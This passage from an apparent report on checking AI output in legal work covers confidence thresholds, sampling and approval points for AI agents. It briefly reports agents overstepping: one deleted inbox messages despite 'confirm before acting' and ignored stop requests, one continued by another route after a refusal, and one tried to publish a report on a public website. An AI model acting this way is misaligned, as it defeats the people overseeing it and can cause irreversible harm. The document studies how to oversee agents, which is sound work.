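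For routing work, how the scores rank the results matters more than their exact values. A firm can correct the values from its own records, but this usually doesn't change the ranking. Researchers measure ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen right result scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. In tests by Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, this figure was 54% to 74% for stated confidence and repeated answers.

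They then trained a small program to combine several signals: whether the text was legible, whether the value was where that field normally appears, whether its format was valid, and whether a second model's output agreed. This raised the figure to between 91% and nearly 100%. The table gives the share of values a firm could accept without review while keeping their error rate at or below a target.

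| Documents | Stated confidence, 10% target | Combined score, 10% target | Combined score, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1–1.6% | 49% | 28% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1–7.0% | 72% | 68% |
| Advertising order forms | 0.1–2.9% | 71% | 41% |

A firm relying on stated confidence would have had to review nearly everything. The combined score did far better, but one wrong value in ten is too many for most legal work. At the 5% target, more than two-thirds of the real invoice values still needed a reviewer. Contracts vary more in layout than invoices do, so position on the page would probably help less.

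A firm can also use its past reviews to score results. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) scored AI classifications of patients' treatment histories by how often doctors had agreed on similar cases. In a simulation, this cut the review needed to reach a 5% residual error rate by 28% compared with using stated confidence, and by 46% compared with reviewing at random. These figures imply that using stated confidence saved about 25% compared with random review, so it is still somewhat useful for deciding what to review first.

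### The share accepted and the errors in it

A higher threshold sends more work to reviewers and leaves fewer errors in the accepted pile. In a hypothetical job with 1,000 extracted clauses, 80 are wrong, and 60 of those errors are in the 200 clauses with the lowest scores. Reviewers check those 200 clauses and catch 54 of those 60 errors, or 90%. The six they miss and the 20 in the 800 clauses nobody checked leave 26 errors.

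If the firm had picked 200 clauses at random, they would have contained about 16 errors, leaving about 66 after review. The scores help a great deal in this example. The table extends the example with more invented figures, assuming that each clause takes three minutes to check.

| Clauses reviewed, lowest scores first | Errors among accepted clauses | Errors left in total | Extra review time per extra error removed |
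|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 80 | – |
| 200 | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 26 | 11 minutes |
| 400 | 10 of 600 (1.7%) | 17 | 1.1 hours |
| 600 | 5 of 400 (1.3%) | 12.5 | 2.2 hours |
| All 1,000 | – | 8 | 4.4 hours |

The last column connects the threshold to the cost equation. If a missed error creates an hour of work for the firm on average, the firm should stop reviewing after the first 200 clauses. If it creates five hours of work, the firm should review everything, and the scores save no time. Missed errors in renewal dates and notice periods may well create that much work, while a misspelled address usually doesn't, so one threshold for all fields makes little sense.

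### Setting a threshold from past work

A firm has to set the threshold by measuring its own work rather than taking it from a vendor's brochure, because the same score can mean different things on different documents.

1. Decide what error rate is tolerable for each kind of result before looking at any scores.
2. Take a random sample of past contracts, run them through the system, and have lawyers mark each result right or wrong against the contract. They should not see the scores. The sample must include contracts that lack the clause in question.
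3. Sort the results by score and plot the share of errors at each level. If errors are as common at the top as at the bottom, the score is useless and the firm should stop here.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors among accepted results within the tolerable rate. Then test it on labelled contracts that played no part in the choice.
5. Send new results below the threshold to reviewers, and accept the rest.
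6. Check a random sample of the accepted results on every large job.
7. Repeat the measurement after any change of model, instructions or type of document.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds a rule for the fourth step. Nobody may lower the threshold after seeing the test errors, and if no threshold meets the target, the firm shouldn't accept any results unread. The paper also counts the errors reviewers miss as part of the loss, as the example above does with its six missed errors.

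The last step is easy to neglect because a new model may be just as accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues found that two sets of answers can be equally accurate but differ in individual decisions, because corrections and new mistakes cancel out. An old threshold may then accept errors that it used to catch.

### Sampling the accepted results

If a firm checks 300 randomly chosen results from the accepted pile and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the pile's error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of the pile were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

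One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. In the invented job, where 2.5% of the accepted clauses are wrong, the sample would contain seven or eight errors on average and would almost certainly reveal the problem.

The calculation assumes that whoever checks the sample finds every error in it. If they catch 90%, a clean sample supports a limit of about 1.1%. The results in the sample also have to be drawn separately. Thirty whole contracts with ten clauses each are quicker to check than 300 clauses drawn from the whole pile, but the firm learns less from them, because one bad scan or unusual template can cause several errors at once.

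At three minutes each, 300 checks take 15 hours, longer than the 10 hours reviewers spent on the 200 low-scoring clauses. This hardly makes sense for a job of 1,000 clauses, but it clearly does for one of 50,000, which needs a sample of about the same size. A firm with many small jobs could spread one sample across them if they use the same system and similar documents.

### Conformal methods

A threshold that looks good on the labelled sample may have been lucky. Conformal methods are statistical rules for choosing a threshold that allow for this luck, and they work with any score, even a badly calibrated one. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, describes a simple version. For each possible threshold, the firm counts the accepted results in its labelled sample and the errors among them, and checks whether

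(errors accepted + 1) ÷ (results accepted + 1) ≤ target error rate

It then uses the lowest threshold that passes. If the labelled sample had the same figures as the invented job, accepting 800 clauses with 20 errors would give 21 ÷ 801, or 2.6%, which meets a 3% target.

This rule is meant to keep the error rate within the target on average, so individual jobs can still exceed it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also uses a stricter kind of rule, which calculates an upper limit on the error rate and requires that limit to meet the target. With 20 errors in 800, the 95% upper limit is about 3.6%, so a firm that wanted 95% confidence in a 3% target would have to raise the threshold or label more contracts. If it tries many thresholds, it also has to correct for the greater chance that one passes by luck.

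Both kinds of rule assume that new work resembles the sample, as if the sample had been drawn at random from the old and new contracts combined. A new client's template, another language or a new model can break this assumption, and the calculation won't show it. The guarantee also applies only to the accepted results as a whole. An overall error rate of 2.5% could mean 0.5% for party names and 10% for termination dates.

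Gurram tested such rules on 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the values were correct according to the study's automatic answer key. Gurram ran each rule 40 times on different random divisions of the receipts, with a target error rate of 10% among accepted values.

| Guarantee | Share accepted unread | Error rate among them | Trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
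| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| With 90% confidence, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| With 90% confidence, adjusted for errors that cluster in the same receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| With 90% confidence, counting receipts instead of values | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The average guarantee missed the target in nearly half of the trials, as expected from a rule that aims just below it. The strongest guarantee accepted almost no values, and none at all in 19 of the 40 trials. The scoring method also differed between the first row and the others, so the stronger guarantee doesn't explain the whole drop in accepted values. But a vendor who advertises a "guaranteed" error rate should have to say which kind of guarantee it offers.

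Errors tend to cluster within a receipt, which cut the effective size of Gurram's samples roughly in half. For the same reason, 500 labelled clauses from 25 contracts provide much less information than 500 from 250 contracts.

Gurram also reports the effect of building the score and setting the threshold on the same documents. On an earlier set of about half the data, this accepted 41.6% of the values with an error rate of 12.7%, and 95% of the trials missed the target. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2% and the share accepted to 26.6%. A firm testing a vendor's tool should therefore use contracts the vendor has never seen.

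One version of the method accepted 32.6% of the values from Claude Sonnet 5 but only 16.7% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although it met the 10% target on average with both. The automatic answer key had marked some correct values as errors. When three people checked 149 accepted values, they found only two wrong (1.3%). If the key had instead marked wrong values as correct, the tool would have looked safer than it was.

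### Tests on contracts and case law

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) reports the test closest to a law firm's contract work. CUAD is a public collection of 510 contracts in which experts marked the passages for 41 types of clause. Tekin used an older language model, RoBERTa, and set a threshold for each clause type using 62 contracts, aiming to find 90% of the marked passages. On 102 other contracts, the system found 82.2%.

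Some of the shortfall was predictable, since 12 types of clause could not reach 90% even on the 62 contracts. Another type, source code escrow (in which a third party holds a copy of the software's code), never appeared in those contracts, so it had no threshold. The system missed all five passages of the escrow clause in the one test contract that had one.

The more serious problem was that the system often returned a passage when the contract had no clause of the type it was looking for. It did this in 45.4% of 2,938 such cases. It never did so for governing law clauses, but only 19 test contracts lacked one, and by Tekin's calculation no errors in 19 contracts is compatible with an error rate of up to 16.8%. Only nine of the 41 clause types had at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without it. A firm that labels 100 contracts will also have too few examples of rare clauses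 to measure the error rate reliably, so it should send those clauses to a reviewer.

These figures don't describe current models. The thresholds were also designed to find as many passages as possible, which encourages false results. Tekin revised them after seeing earlier test results, though the revision used only the 62 contracts. The difficulty with absent clauses is probably more general. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five small models and found that scores based on their output barely distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A firm would do better to measure two error rates, one for wrong values and one for clauses the system reports but the contract lacks.

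Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models available in October 2026. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a US court opinion and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged to the case the passage cited. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

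Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 questions that had no right one. In one example, all six picked the same wrong holding, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the error. Demir also tested decision models, a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious decision model, Jev, picked a holding in only 30% of the questions without a right one, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that had a right one.

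Combining the two types worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding for 18.4% of held-out questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%. Needless reviews, where the right holding was available but the question went to a person anyway, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is roughly one more needless review for each wrong holding avoided, which is worthwhile even for an internal memo.

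Still, 9.4% is far too high to accept the answers unread. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a needless review, Demir finds that the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations then fall to about 2% or less. The factor of ten is only an illustration, as Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is. Questions from which the right answer has been deliberately removed may also be harder than ordinary research.

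### Document review in litigation

Lawyers already use this kind of sampling in technology-assisted review, where software sorts discovery documents. They usually measure recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process found, which is a catch rate for relevant documents instead of errors. The parties can agree on a recall target and test whether the process met it by sampling the documents that the software marked irrelevant.

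Suppose, with invented figures, that a review of 100,000 documents finds 8,100 relevant documents and discards 90,000. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. At that rate, the whole discarded pile would contain about 900 relevant documents, so recall is 8,100 ÷ (8,100 + 900), or 90%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 85% and 94%.

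The 1% alone doesn't show what share of the relevant documents the review missed. If the review had found only 900 relevant documents, the same 1% in the same discarded pile would mean that it had missed half of all the relevant documents. The same problem arises in contract extraction, where the contracts marked "no such clause" are equivalent to the discarded pile. A firm that samples only the extracted clauses will never see the ones the system missed. The firm should also sample the contracts in which the system found nothing, and compare the number of missed clauses with the number found.

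### One brief against many clauses

Williams objects that statistical methods do not apply to generated briefs, because each brief is a separate piece of writing and judging one gives us no information about the next.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to extracting clauses from contracts, even if the system is generative. The firm has a fixed set of contracts and asks the same questions of each. A lawyer can check most answers in a few minutes by opening the contract, and an error rate is a sensible standard if no single clause is critical. Measuring that rate beforehand is also the kind of testing that the ABA's Opinion 512 accepts as a reason to check less. If one clause could decide the deal, somebody should read it whatever its score.

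Williams is mostly right about briefs, though the claim that statistics do not apply goes too far. A firm could count the wrong page numbers in all its briefs over a year and get a valid error rate for its drafting. But if that rate is 2%, a brief with 40 citations has about a 55% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), assuming errors are independent. The court will judge that brief, not the firm's average, and under *Park* the lawyer who signs it must read every cited case anyway.

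Confidence scores also cover only what is in the brief, so a controlling case that the brief leaves out gets no score. The firm can't easily build a labelled sample of legal arguments either, because lawyers may disagree about which ones are right.

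## Placing approval points in multi-step AI workflows

Linked passages, citation checkers and confidence scores deal with text that an AI system has already written. An agent also takes actions with tools such as search, document editing or email, so it could file a paper with a court before anyone has read it. To prevent this, a firm can set approval points, steps where the agent must stop until a named person decides whether it may continue. If the firm chooses these points well, nobody has to review most of the other steps. No published trial appears to have tested this with lawyers, so the evidence comes from studies of programmers and members of the public, and from one simulation of legal document review.

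### How an agent handles a legal task

A lawyer gives the agent a goal, such as preparing a motion to dismiss. A language model divides the task into steps and picks a tool for the first one, perhaps a search of the client's documents. Software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which uses them to choose the next step. This continues until the model treats the task as finished or requests help. Each choice depends on earlier results, so the lawyer can't know at the start exactly what the agent will do.

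Many legal agents do clerical work. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists agents that collect basic facts from new clients, book consultations, sort email and route documents. Vendors now promise much more. In a June 2026 Law Gazette article, Goodman quotes an executive at the legal AI company Legora who says agents can "execute legal workflows end-to-end with human lawyer oversight". She also describes Lavern, a free system with 67 specialist agents. Its documents go through ten rounds of automatic verification before a person reviews the output.

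### Why checking only at the end is weak

Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent gets all ten steps right in 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰). Raising that to 95% would require about 99.5% accuracy at each step.

This calculation treats all errors alike, but an early one can invalidate all the work after it. Suppose an agent is drafting a brief in a dispute over a supply contract. An amendment says that Delaware law governs, but the agent misses it and assumes New York law. It then finds real New York cases and quotes them accurately. A lawyer who checks the finished brief citation by citation finds nothing wrong, because the agent made its error when reading the contract, which the brief may not even quote. If the lawyer does notice the error, most of the research and drafting has to be redone.

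*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) measured when an agent made its first error. The agent, built on GPT-4o, looked for privileged documents, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, which a party may withhold from the other side. Its runs averaged 7.8 steps, and the first error came at step 3.2 on average. The paper concludes that errors start early and compound. If rare errors were equally likely at every step, the first would come at about step 4.4, so these errors were only somewhat early. But more than half of the run was still to come after the first error.

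A review at the end also comes too late for irreversible actions, such as sending a privileged document to the other side. Other errors stay hidden for years. A product director at the legal software company iManage told Goodman that opponents tend to catch AI errors in court papers, but mistakes in contracts surface only when something goes wrong.

### Rating the steps

A firm can choose its approval points before the agent starts work:

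1. List the steps, including every tool the agent can use and every action that reaches someone outside the firm.
2. Rate each step from 1 to 3 on four questions: how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, how hard the harm would be to undo, and how hard the error would be to notice later.
3. Multiply the four ratings. Put approval points at the steps with the highest products and automatic checks at those in the middle, and leave the rest alone.
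4. Decide what the reviewer will see at each approval point.
5. Name the person who decides, and a deputy.
6. Decide what the agent does if that person refuses or doesn't answer.
7. Record the exact version the reviewer saw, the decision, the reason, the name and the time.

The product sorts the steps only roughly. A harm rated 3 isn't exactly three times as bad as one rated 1, so the difference between 24 and 27 means very little. A firm should also add an approval point for any action that could do serious, permanent harm, even if an error is so unlikely that the product stays low.

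The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. It counts final decisions in legal work as high-stakes and sending communications as irreversible. Read literally, the framework would require approval for every email, including one that confirms an appointment. A firm can use the ratings to help distinguish that email from a settlement offer.

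Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues (2026), in *SerenAI*, propose explicit human confirmation for deadline calculation, filing decisions, compliance approval and contract termination. The list is sensible, but they did not test whether confirmation at these steps prevents errors, and they say their own system has not been shown to be reliable enough for legal work.

At an approval point, the software has to block the agent until a person approves, because the agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. IMDA similarly recommends removing an agent's access to a tool rather than telling it not to use the tool.

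The firm also has to plan for what happens when a reviewer refuses approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person refused several requests and the agent continued by another route. The person couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit. In legal work, after a refusal, the agent should return to the step that caused the problem and then rerun every later step that relied on it.

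If nobody answers an approval request, IMDA advises denying the action by default. This is right for an email to the other side but dangerous for a court filing at 11 p.m. on the last day, because the filing could miss its deadline. Naming a deputy approver and setting an internal deadline a day or two before the real one would reduce this risk.

Who reviews the work matters as much as which step they review. Goodman describes *Cork & Anor v Smith*, in which a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons gave an English court inaccurate material from an AI tool. The lawyers responsible for the case didn't know the associate had used AI. The judge could read the chat transcript, which showed the tool had repeatedly reminded the associate to check the citations. A log can therefore count against a firm that records warnings but ignores them.

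### Four kinds of approval

A lawyer can approve the agent's plan before the main work begins. The plan is a short list of the steps and arguments the agent intends to pursue, and the lawyer can edit it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems, such as the coding agent Devin, ask for approval of the plan instead of every step. Adding a missing argument at this stage takes almost no effort. But the agent may later depart from the plan, so approving it doesn't guarantee the result.

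When approving sources and facts, the lawyer checks that the agent has the right documents and has read them correctly. In the supply contract example, a lawyer who looked for amendments at this point would have found the Delaware clause before the agent did any research.

Before approving an action that sends something outside the firm, the reviewer checks the exact file, the recipient and the attachments. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets a coding agent work without permission prompts but reviews each item that affects other teams. A law firm could give an agent similar freedom with internal drafts.

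The final signature covers the whole filing, and the lawyer must still check it even if someone approved every earlier step. In US federal courts, a filing counts as signed when a lawyer authorizes it through their electronic filing account and their name is in the signature block. An AI agent therefore shouldn't have the password to that account.

### A court filing from intake to submission

Suppose the client in the supply contract dispute has been sued in a US federal court and wants to file a motion to dismiss. The ratings below are invented. The firm requires approval for steps whose ratings multiply to 24 or more, uses an automatic check for products from 6 to 23, and adds no check below 6.

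| Step | Likelihood of error | Harm | Hard to undo | Hard to notice later | Product | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and name the incoming papers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Neither |
| Extract the court, service date and governing law | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 | Approval of facts |
| Calculate the deadline | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 36 | Approval, on the same screen |
| Choose the arguments | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 24 | Approval of the plan |
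| Find and select authorities | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 27 | Approval of sources |
| Write the draft | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Neither, until the final reading |
| Check the citations | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | Automatic check |
| Format the motion and attach exhibits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Automatic check |
| Sign | – | – | – | – | – | Lawyer's signature, whatever the ratings |
| Submit to the court | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Approval of the outward action |
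| Confirm that the court received it | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | Automatic check |

The response deadline shows why the first approval point comes so early. A defendant in federal court usually has 21 days from service to respond, but a defendant in the US that agrees to waive formal service has 60 days from the date of the request. If the agent mistakes ordinary service for a waiver, it may set the deadline more than a month late. A conventional program can count the days correctly, but only if it has the right starting facts. The reviewer should therefore see the service document next to the calculated date.

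When approving sources, the lawyer reads the selected cases and looks for missing ones before the agent writes anything. *Park* requires the reading anyway, so this mostly moves work earlier. The lawyer still has to check the finished draft's statements about each case against the case itself.

The citation check needs the text of the decisions. Steptoe describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief, then checked it for errors with Claude, Gemini and Grok. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations were invented and fined him $10,000. Looking up the cases in a database and searching their text would have had a better chance of catching the invented quotations.

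Before submission, the software should confirm that the file is identical to the one the lawyer signed. If the agent has changed even a heading since then, the approval no longer applies.

This design has five decisions: facts and deadline, plan, sources, signature and submission. Each saves time overall only if it prevents more rework than the review takes. Suppose the agent gets a basic fact wrong in 5% of filings, and redoing the research and draft takes 10 hours. A 15-minute check that catches 80% of these errors prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, of rework per filing. It saves more if the final reading would have missed some of the errors.

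### Approval without reading

People who see many approval requests often stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. A cautious firm that requires approval at every step may therefore get less careful review.

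The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check caught 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding human review after the check would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the automatic check and doesn't report its false flag rate in this test. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A lawyer whose name is on the motion has much more reason to check carefully, though the earlier court cases give reason to doubt that this is enough.

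In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. This is some evidence that people engage with a plan more than with a long series of small requests, which supports putting an approval point at the plan. The high approval rate doesn't prove that customers are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless, and customers might reject plans because they changed their minds as well as because they caught errors.

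Asking for approval less often doesn't solve the problem on its own. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

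The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group asked to approve each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. A law firm that writes "ask the partner" beside every step may likewise postpone its decisions to a time when the partner is busy. But Yan's three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show which feature caused the difference.

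### What the reviewer sees

Even in the first part of the coding sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Many requests also don't give people the information they need to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the request was uninformative.

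*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval request should show. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the data came from.

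Eighty volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays. The last two displays in the table contained the same information, arranged differently.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
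| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with a statement of the combined effect linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display cut unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points compared with the short description and took 17 seconds longer, which is trivial for a filing with five approval points. Its advantage over the full log is less certain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, the two displays had seven unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

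These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because reviewing was their whole task and half the requests were unsafe. A lawyer who sees one bad request in a hundred is in a situation more like the testers'.

For the court filing, the submission screen could show that exhibit C comes from the client's emails with its lawyer and that the filing will make it public, with a link to the emails. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. But the reviewer depends on software to trace where each document came from. Hossain and colleagues' tracing software detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and any violation it misses never appears on the screen.

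### Fixed and triggered approval points

The five approvals in the court filing occur in every case. An agent can also stop when its uncertainty passes a threshold, much as extracted clauses with low confidence scores go to a reviewer. Sinha and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 synthetic documents. The agent classified each document ten times and passed it to an attorney if the answers disagreed too much.

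| When an attorney reviewed a document | Share sent to attorneys | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 8.3% |
| High disagreement only | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Moderate disagreement or more | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Even low disagreement | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Always | 100% | 0.4% |

The trigger clearly helped. If attorneys had reviewed a random 23.7% of the documents, about 6.4% of the privileged ones would have been wrongly cleared, twice as many as with the trigger. But Sinha and colleagues call the 3.2% result "comparable" to full manual review, which is hard to accept when the error rate is eight times that of full manual review. In a case with 1,000 privileged documents, the firm would release 32 instead of four.

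The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The agent working alone had a reported recall of 74%, which would normally mean it missed 26% of the privileged documents, not the reported 8.3%. The documents were synthetic, and a study with working attorneys is still to come, so a firm shouldn't use these rates to set its own threshold.

This kind of trigger misses errors that the agent repeats every time. The mistake about Delaware law could easily be one of these, because an agent that never opened the amendment has no evidence against New York law. Requiring a person to approve the facts every time gives them a chance to catch the mistake, however confident the agent is.

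Fixed approval points miss risks that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic reports that when its coding agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website instead. An automatic check stopped it. A law firm that required approval only for emails and court filings would not have required approval for this action. IMDA advises denying any new kind of action until someone has written a rule for it, which would cover such cases. IMDA also suggests stopping an agent that behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its task. This trigger works even if the agent doesn't report any uncertainty.

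The agent's uncertainty is a reasonable trigger for human review when there are thousands of similar decisions, as in a first sort of documents, provided the firm also checks a sample of what the agent accepted. The few decisions that shape a whole filing, or send it out, need human approval at a fixed point every time.

### AI-run law firms

The best-documented legal deployment is Garfield.Law, which helps businesses in England recover debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it in spring 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm*, the system checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit, writes the letters required before a lawsuit, drafts and submits the claim form, and prepares the documents for trial.

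The SRA says that Garfield cannot propose case law and takes each step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. The ban on case law removes the riskiest research step instead of adding a reviewer to it. Removing a risky step is probably the most reliable control where the work allows it.

Client approval catches factual errors more reliably than legal ones. A business owner knows whether a customer paid an invoice but is unlikely to notice that the system has applied the wrong time limit. Garfield therefore needs a lawyer as well. Its co-founder, Philip Young, said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he was monitoring all the documents in live claims and would later move to risk-based sampling. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a lawyer was checking the documents that language models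 had helped create, and software with fixed rules had overall control.

LawFairy, an immigration service that the SRA authorised in February 2026, uses fixed rules for questions with objective criteria and flags those that need judgment, such as whether an applicant is credible, for human input. A lawyer interviewed by Thomas warned that such a system may miss an exception that its rules leave out, and would then process a difficult case without flagging it.

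The Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, is more wary. Its *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* supports AI where it is likely to benefit clients or the running of a practice. But Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the guidance rates agents as high-risk and says barristers should approach them with "absolute caution". Neither regulator's published conditions, as described in these sources, require the people who approve the steps to catch a set share of errors.

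*Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) describes a system at Meta that turns legal texts into specifications for engineers. Experts see each AI suggestion beside the source text and make the final decision. The evaluation measured the quality of the suggestions, but not how many bad ones the experts rejected.

Young told Thomas that lawyers now rarely change Garfield's work, and that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right about routine debt claims, where a tired reviewer can introduce mistakes. But a lawyer who has stopped reading closely would also change very little, and Young did not say how many errors Garfield's lawyers and clients had missed.

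## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Two offices whose reviewers rarely change AI work can release very different numbers of errors. Suppose each accepts 95 of 100 AI outputs unchanged. In the first, four outputs are wrong, and the reviewers reject all four plus one correct output, so the office releases no errors. In the second, 15 are wrong and the reviewers reject only five, so the office releases ten.

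acceptance rate = 1 − (error rate × catch rate) − (share correct × false flag rate)

An office that knows only its acceptance rate can't work out the three rates on the right. Williams instead describes measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, for a given tool and task. Researchers have measured both for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but there are very few such figures for legal work. The clearest is from the Default Assistant trial, where assisted law students caught about 84% of the defects.

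### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in an early and much-cited experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Many also followed wrong instructions from the aid, even though accurate gauges contradicted them. A lawyer makes the same kinds of mistake by overlooking a case that the AI system left out or by accepting its false statement of law.

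Catch rates depend partly on how much work a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. So review software probably lowers the catch rate if it lets reviewers accept a clause with one click but requires a written reason to reject it. A firm can easily fix this by asking for a page reference whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the clause.

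Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did the kind of task they do at work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. But experts also know more, so these studies can't show whether motivation or skill explains the difference.

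*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task less often than members of the public did. Neither result comes from lawyers, although over-reliance was also rare among the law students in the Default Assistant trial.

AI drafts are also easy to read, and people tend to believe what they can read easily. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. Because the experiment varied the colour of the print rather than the quality of the prose, applying its result to a well-written brief is only a reasonable guess. No published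 experiment appears to have varied the polish of a legal draft and counted the errors lawyers missed.

Time pressure changes which information people look at as well as how fast they work. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1988), people choosing between gambles with a 15-second limit worked faster and looked at only part of the information. A hurried lawyer might likewise read the linked passage and skip the amendment. The Default Assistant trial gave all its students the same time limit, so it doesn't show how much a shorter one would have hurt their performance.

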